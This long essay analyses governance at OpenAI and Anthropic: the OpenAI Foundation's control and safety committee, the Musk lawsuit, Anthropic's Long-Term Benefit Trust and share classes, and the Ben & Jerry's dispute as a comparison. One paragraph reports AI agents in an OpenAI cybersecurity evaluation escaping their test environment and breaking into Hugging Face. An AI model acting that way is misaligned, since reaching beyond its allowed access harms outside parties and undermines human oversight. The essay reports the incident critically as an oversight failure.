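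The argument about capital is hard to dismiss. Donations had proved insufficient by 2018, and by late 2024 investors were refusing to supply money on the old terms. If OpenAI had kept those terms and fallen far behind its rivals, the non-profit would have controlled a company with little influence. However, the argument assumes that OpenAI must build the most advanced models itself. The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. The attorneys general made the business adopt the Charter, but this commitment is not in its certificate of incorporation.

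OpenAI says it first did research toward AGI and then "became a product company", learning from how people used its systems. It regards selling products as part of its mission rather than a distraction from it. Taylor likewise wrote that the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". But the rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety is necessary only if the two can conflict.

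Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The dismissal of Altman is an obvious exception, though its reversal supports Weissman's case more than OpenAI's. Not For Private Gain was less critical and considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024.

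### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped fund and enriching themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found on May 18 that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day, OPB reports.

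The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so its verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. The jury also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk had weakened his own claim by hiring away OpenAI's employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

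Kolter's testimony was more informative than the verdict. He said under oath that the safety committee had twice formally requested a model's delay. He also said that its requests for more data had held up other models before their final review, and that he recalled no pushback from the company. This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what the business wants. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

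Taylor's testimony fits less well with OpenAI's account of its structure. When a lawyer asked whether the non-profit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the business "does AI research and ensures safety", while the non-profit was "a grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the non-profit runs no laboratory. Still, he chairs both boards, and the agreements with the attorneys general give the non-profit the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

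### The first year under the new rules

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with twenty commitments in the agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, for which it had little or no direct evidence. It found possible breaches of three, which concern the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the resources that the business owes the Foundation, and the independence of the directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The coalition had opposed the restructuring from the start, so it had little reason to be generous, but OpenAI could have answered many of its questions by publishing the contracts.

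The hardest test of the Foundation's control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious behavior by agents to this evaluation, but they saw no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. The Foundation is supposed to have the final say on decisions like these. OpenAI later paused some training and said the safety committee would oversee its investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

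The committee may not have had the means to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

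The philanthropy also started slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is a large sum for a new charity but less than 1% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, but the Foundation is not subject to that rule. It could argue that it should hire staff to choose projects before spending billions, although Taylor had presented early access to money as one of the main benefits of the restructuring.

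On September 9, after the coalition had finished its assessment, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

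Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business. That makes him the second director who serves only the Foundation, and he joined about seven weeks before the deadline for appointing a second. He gives the committee another member who can judge technical evidence about a model without relying on the company's interpretation. He cannot make up for a lack of staff, and most of the Foundation's other directors still serve on both boards.

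### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public. It was then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Altman postponed the listing in September, saying it would come at an "ill-advised moment", according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 and that most of its revenue now came from business customers, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

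OpenAI has kept raising private money. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In September it had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

Each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which is about 23% of $852 billion, so earlier sales had probably diluted the original 26%. Dilution does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N shares, but it does make it easier for other shareholders to remove them. To reach two-thirds without the Foundation, the others would need about 87% of the remaining shares if it held 23%, but only 74% if it held 10%.

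Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a stock market listing. The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Investors who wanted it to do so would have to persuade a board most of whose members also sit on the board of the company that needs the investors' money.

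## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, and the following year they provided for guardians of the company's mission in Anthropic's first investment documents. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the business it oversees, these guardians have no financial stake. They are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose single share carries no claim on profits but lets them choose a majority of the company's directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust kept this right, and the seven founders gained control of almost every other shareholder vote.

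### The design of 2023

When Anthropic published the trust's design in 2023, it argued that AI may do much of its harm or good to people who never deal with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with the company. Directors answer only to shareholders and often receive shares as pay, so they have no personal reason to use the freedom that the law on public benefit corporations gives them. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, which could replace directors who neglected the mission.

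The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but a purpose trust serves an aim, in this case Anthropic's mission. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances its shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They also receive notice of certain actions that could greatly change the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions. If they object, they have to act through the directors they have chosen, so the notice is much more useful when those directors can outvote the rest of the board.

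Anthropic thought the trustees would matter most in extreme situations, and did not expect them to get involved in ordinary commercial decisions. They might, for example, make sure that managers had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else.

John Morley of Yale Law School and lawyers from Wilson Sonsini helped design the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers call the trust an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Anthropic called it an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to other companies.

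### The trustees

The trust has five seats. The first trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

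By October 2026 only Shah remained. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth place was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models, had joined and left in the meantime.

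Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and since then the trustees have picked their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they do so by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, but they are paid for their time, reportedly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

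These rules protect the trustees as a group from investors, who have no part in choosing them, but they protect individual trustees less well. Trustees who often disagree with the others need their votes to stay on after their one-year term ends, so the trust could gradually fill with people who think alike. A longer fixed term would give dissenters more security but make a bad choice harder to correct.

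### From one seat to a majority

At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. This was due to rise to three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic said it was moving slowly because it wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untested structure and thought a young company worked best with few people involved in its decisions. At the same time, it gave its newer investors a board seat of their own.

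The board later grew to seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to fill four of them. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The trust's other choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur.

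The trust's majority lasted less than six weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had not replaced Kreps by early October, when loops complained that it should "really get on filling that vacant seat". Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei had the deciding vote if the board split evenly between the two groups.

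Anthropic was designing its stock market listing during those months. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special share for the founders. The trustees were a director short while the company settled how much power its founders would have, though they could have filled the seat at any time. Amodei may not have been able to break a tie in a vote on the share, since he would probably have had a conflict of interest.

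### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, which separate ownership of the company from control of it.

| Class | Holders | Votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, which holds one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
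| T | The LTBT, which holds one share | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The quoted phrase comes from the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). General matters are those that normally go to all shareholders, such as mergers and shareholder proposals. They also include electing the three directors the trust does not choose, two of whom are Dario and Daniela Amodei.

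The founders' share does not have a fixed number of votes. If A is the number of Class A votes and F is the number of votes the founders' share casts, then

**F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A**

With 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion, enough to win by about 40 million votes even if every Class A share opposed it. If Anthropic then sold another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would automatically rise to about 12.05 billion votes, so the company can keep selling stock without weakening the founders' control. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares in its prospectus that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

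The founders hold the share through a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

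If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also count for it. Ordinary shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked, which is unlikely with seven members unless someone abstains.

Founders often control technology companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic differs because a trust chooses most of its board and because its founders' votes are held by a group rather than one person. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him, while Mark Zuckerberg can decide a shareholder vote at Meta alone.

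The founders' votes also depend little on how much of the company they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price, and the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in the controlling vote. If all seven did, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

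This makes it easier for them to put research before revenue, because investors can't vote them out for accepting lower profits, though investors also can't require them to put research first. Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charitable causes, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price. Each founder's remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion, and a founder who cares about the charities also has a reason to want the pledged 80% to be worth more.

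### Partners with shares but no votes

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, together more than a quarter of the company, but neither had a say in general votes.

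If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become Class A shares and gain votes. The founders' share would then gain votes too and keep its 50.1%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, which gives it no control over the company. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at 846.8 million shares, or roughly a twentieth of Anthropic, which is a large sum for good causes.

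Suppliers can influence a company that depends on them even without votes. Their contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026, nearly all for computing. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to pressure Anthropic. The money from the listing should make such pressure less effective for now, since the company kept about $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees and expenses.

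### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was taking too many risks with a new model, they could not dismiss him themselves. The prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, who could dismiss him without any other director's support on a full board of seven. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed.

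Amodei would probably remain a director, because his board seat depends on the general vote, which the founders control. He might also keep his part in the founders' share. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, lists the ways a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC: leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause".

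The legal route is simple, but OpenAI's board also had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, and it backed down when staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders could make a similar threat, since Daniela Amodei is president, Brown runs computing and Olah leads important research. But a founder who quits can lose membership of Founder LLC, and the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. If five founders left, they could lose their control of the general vote. The threat would still be serious, because the trustees might be left with a company that had lost its best researchers, but the founders would lose more by carrying it out than OpenAI's staff would have.

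The founders cannot easily dismiss a chief executive on their own. Their share lets them choose only three directors, so they would need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust.

### Filling a trust seat

When a trustee leaves, the others choose a replacement by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic says they choose "in consultation with the company". With four trustees in office, a replacement needs three votes, so a two-to-two split leaves the seat empty.

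Daniela Amodei, one of the company's top managers, sits on that committee, which hears about new trustees in advance. Nasdaq allows this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. The committee does not choose the trustees, and some consultation is sensible because a trustee needs to work with the company. But managers who learn a candidate's name before the vote can argue against someone they expect to be difficult.

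When a director chosen by the trust leaves, the trustees elect the next one. Zinner reports that they need additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. That approval most likely comes from employees, because their Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". If so, the trust could choose three directors alone, but employees could reject its candidate for the fourth seat.

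Such a vote could deny the trust a majority on the seven-member board. The trust needs all four of its seats for that, and staff could leave it with three by rejecting one candidate after another. Employees may be good judges of a director, because they know the technology and many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. But many also own stock in the company, so a candidate who promised to delay models for longer tests might worry them as shareholders.

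### Approving a merger

A Delaware merger normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of the voting shares. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors can block a merger in the board vote, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. Other shareholders cannot block a deal that both groups want or force through one that either group opposes.

Suppose a large technology company offered $150 for each Anthropic share, compared with the offering price of $83. Nearly all Class A holders might want to accept, but if the founders refused, the merger would get at most 49.9% of the vote and fail. The company could instead buy Class A shares directly from their owners. Even if it bought every Class A share, the founders could still outvote it in every general vote, and it would have no right to choose the trust's four directors.

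Suppose the founders wanted to sell, perhaps because Anthropic was running out of money for computing, and the trustees thought the buyer was careless about safety. The trustees should learn of the plan early, and the directors they elected could refuse it even if the buyer offered the highest price. This gives the public some protection against such a sale. It would be less useful in a financial crisis, when the directors might have to choose between a careless buyer and bankruptcy.

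### Ending the trust

Anthropic's original design included ways to change or end the trust. The company expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions also let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic would have had more time to correct the design and the stakes would be higher. Reports before the listing put the required majority at 85% of the votes.

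A rule like this is a supermajority removal clause, which critics call a kill switch. The argument for one is that guardians may use their power badly. In Unilever's dispute with the directors who guarded the mission of its ice cream brand Ben & Jerry's, the law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the directors "couldn't easily be removed". The argument against a removal clause is that it gives the final say to the people the guardians are supposed to restrain.

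The company's certificate of incorporation has never fully stated the rule. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that under an earlier version, changing the trust's provisions required a large shareholder majority and at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that would be six directors, including at least three of the four elected by the trust. In the version in force in October 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

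It is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing. The trust's share has no expiration date, according to Lichtenberg. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL also reports that, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's stock will disappear. There is almost certainly still a way around the trustees, although it may now depend on founders and employees instead of a large majority of investors.

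If the 85% rule did survive and applies to the general vote, the listing changed who can use it. All the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote, so investors can no longer reach 85% without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. If the rule counts only Class A votes, the founders' stake of roughly 15% of Class A is about enough to block an 85% majority, but they would lose that block as they gave their shares away.

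By either count, outside investors would find it very hard to end the trust while the founders supported it. The trust is much less secure if the founders turn against it. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would then need only the employees' votes to end it, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way.

### When the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Reuters report in Ya Libnan adds that founders may have successors, who also count toward the minimum. If the founders can arrange successors easily, their control could last much longer than their careers.

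When the share lapses, Class A shareholders will have the whole general vote and will choose the three directors the founders choose now. The trust will still choose four directors, but the founders will no longer be there to oppose it or help the employees overrule it. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He is probably right about the board, but investors will also gain, through their Class A shares, a veto over mergers that they do not have today.

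Anthropic has tried to limit how quickly investors could use their new power. After the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so shareholders won't be able to replace all their directors in one year. Most large American companies have moved to electing every director annually. Anthropic chose staggered terms instead, apparently in part to make a hostile takeover harder.

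The company has also considered what would happen if its Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. That protection is weak, because the law lets directors decide how much weight to give that purpose, and the new stockholder would choose most of the directors.

### Critics of the trust

The earliest criticism was that outsiders could not check the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The company had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could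 appoint.

Anthropic's main answer was that an untested design needed to be both durable and correctable. This justifies a failsafe, but not secrecy about its terms. Publishing a rule does not make it harder to change, and the public cannot judge how independent the trustees are without knowing the threshold.

Critics also doubt that trustees will oppose the people who selected them. No earlier trustees existed to choose the first five, so Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose them after a year of searching and interviewing. Four of the five have since left, but the first trustees chose their successors, who chose others, so the founders' original preferences may still influence who serves. Defenders of the trust reply that managers may persuade trustees to accept a candidate but cannot appoint one.

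The trustees' expertise has also moved away from AI safety. Of the first five trustees, only Christiano had made a career in technical safety research. The four in office at the time of the prospectus came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The cover of Anthropic's prospectus, however, lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

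Shah, the trust's chairman, has defended the broader mix. When Bernanke joined, Shah said that the institutions built around AI would matter as much as the technology, and that Bernanke had led the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis with independence and judgment. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. The trustees' main job is to choose directors. A former central banker may be very good at that, and may also be better than a safety researcher at standing up to a powerful company. But trustees without technical training will need to rely on other people to recognize when a model is dangerous.

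They could choose directors with that training, but so far they have mostly chosen people with experience of running large organizations. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom is an AI researcher. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it cited his years of getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale. That experience is relevant because drug companies have to test their products before selling them. But drug companies also answer to regulators who can refuse approval, and Anthropic's committee has no comparable regulator behind it.

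The most practical objection is that a dangerous release might never come before the board. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who commented on the prospectus, saw no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions, and the trustees have no authority to make them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions on the way to transformative AI, but this expectation is easier to ignore than a rule would be, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

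A board can demand to see any decision, and the trustees can replace directors who fail to ask. This works only if the trustees learn of a problem while there is still time to act. The formal notices cover changes such as the transfer of a powerful model, as distinct from an ordinary release to customers. Some critics have proposed that the trust hire its own full-time staff, including someone who works inside Anthropic, reports directly to the trustees, holds no stock and cannot be fired by the company.

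## What mission-controlled companies outside AI show

Most critics of Anthropic's trust fear that the trustees will be too weak to resist the company. The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a researcher at Harvard, think mission guardians may also do too much, which can harm the mission as well as the investors. AI companies have had such guardians for only a few years, too short a time to settle the question. Companies that make ice cream, chocolate, medicines and lenses have had similar arrangements for decades.

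### Guardians who do too little

The theory that guardians do too little begins with the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies to AI. Hart and Zingales consider a listed company that avoids a profitable but harmful activity. A bidder who plans to take up that activity offers shareholders more than the market price. A shareholder who would prefer the company to stay clean will still sell if, in simplified form,

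**g > p × h**

where g is the extra money from the bid, p is the chance that this shareholder's decision settles the outcome, and h is what the shareholder would pay to prevent the harm.

Suppose someone owns 100 shares and the bidder offers $5 a share above the market price, so g is $500. The shareholder would pay $10,000 to prevent the harm but has a one in 100,000 chance, p, of deciding the outcome. The harm therefore counts for 10 cents against the $500 gain, and the shareholder sells. Someone who owned most of the shares would decide the outcome alone, so p would be 1 and the harm would count in full.

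Directors who want to keep their jobs take up the harmful activity themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Their remedies include a mission written into the company's charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and a board that investors cannot easily replace. Anthropic has since adopted some version of each.

*Amoral Drift* argues that these remedies guard against the wrong people. A start-up has little cash and cannot easily borrow, so it pays its engineers and sometimes its computing suppliers in shares. An engineer on a salary gains little if the company doubles in value and loses a job if it fails, which is some reason to prefer caution, but owning shares weakens that reason. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Engineers and suppliers can also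 stop working, which hurts a company far more than a shareholder's complaint.

The chapter explains OpenAI's November 2023 crisis this way, though it calls the explanation speculation. It also considers ways to change the incentives. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over about three years, but someone would have to measure safety, and some dangers take longer to appear. The company could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission. That requires lenders who will give up money for a good cause, and there are probably far too few to finance a leading AI lab.

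### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that guardians may give in to such pressure. Their own argument starts from the fact that investors cannot replace the guardians, and that nobody can measure the benefit to humanity well enough to write a contract that rewards guardians for it. A guardian who misjudges a situation or pursues a personal cause therefore faces no penalty. They call such guardians "agents without principals", and use "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted.

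They add that a company cannot know who its later guardians will be. The first may be sensible people the founders know well, but their successors may have different priorities.

The theory that guardians do too little implies that they need more protection from employees and business partners, while the theory that they do too much implies that investors need a way to remove them. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's has the longest record. Fried worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, so he is not a complete outsider.

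### Ben & Jerry's and the agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through shares with extra votes after it went public. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers became interested. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 for $326 million. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with a board it could not choose.

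| | Unilever | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| How they are chosen | By Unilever | By one another |
| Main responsibilities | Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Social mission, integrity of the brand and charitable giving |
| Control of staff | Appoints the chief executive, who manages the employees | None |

The independent directors could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. A foreign license therefore fell under both Unilever's authority over operations and the directors' authority over the brand.

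The arrangement worked tolerably well for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. The directors also considered suing Unilever several times, but the two sides kept their disputes private.

### The license decision

Since the late 1980s, an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license in Israel and the territories it occupied. Around 2014, activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's directors to end sales in the occupied territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair of the board in 2018, increasingly took up the issue.

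On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that they had not agreed to this. The promise would have been hard to keep, because Israeli law does not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements.

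Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned things like sustainable farming and charity, and its articles call that mission "nonpartisan". But the same passage commits the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities", so the directors have a better case than Fried and Reiter acknowledge. A mission this broad gives the directors in office a lot of room to decide what it covers.

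### What the decision cost Unilever

Unilever's share price soon fell by as much as 6%, wiping out almost $10 billion of market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The license decision cannot explain all of these losses. Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the initial fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. In January 2022, investors also reacted badly to Unilever's bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business.

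At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Gioino puts these holdings at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's market value of about $150 billion. Selling existing shares also takes no money directly from the company. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he also faced criticism over the GSK bid and had an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, on his board.

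The directors harmed Unilever, which faced lawsuits in two countries, an Israeli competition investigation and a long public quarrel. The evidence that they cost its investors billions is much weaker.

### How Unilever overrode the directors

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories for as long as he liked, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end those sales, but their attempt led to Zinger becoming an owner instead of a licensee. Although Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licensed the business, the directors sued Unilever to undo the deal.

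In a settlement with the directors that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond farmers. It later set those purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. But Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose for the first payment, and an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and censoring their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the accusations.

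Unilever had already decided to leave the ice cream business, and in December 2025 it completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors chosen by the parent company.

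In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims brought by Ben & Jerry's independent directors and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments.

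Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace its charitable foundation, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. Cohen called the appointments improper, but the company said they followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation expects to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins its own legal challenge over lost funding, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

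These events complicate the argument about doing too much. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from investors, although Magnum had already forced those directors out. Fried and Reiter replied that the legality of the removal was in dispute and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. The August ruling makes that reply less persuasive.

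The case therefore supports both theories. The directors overreached in 2021, and they later lost their seats to an owner that controlled the money, the staff and the bylaws. OpenAI's board had more formal power in 2023 but made a similar mistake by acting before it knew whether the people it depended on would accept the decision.

### Companies controlled by foundations

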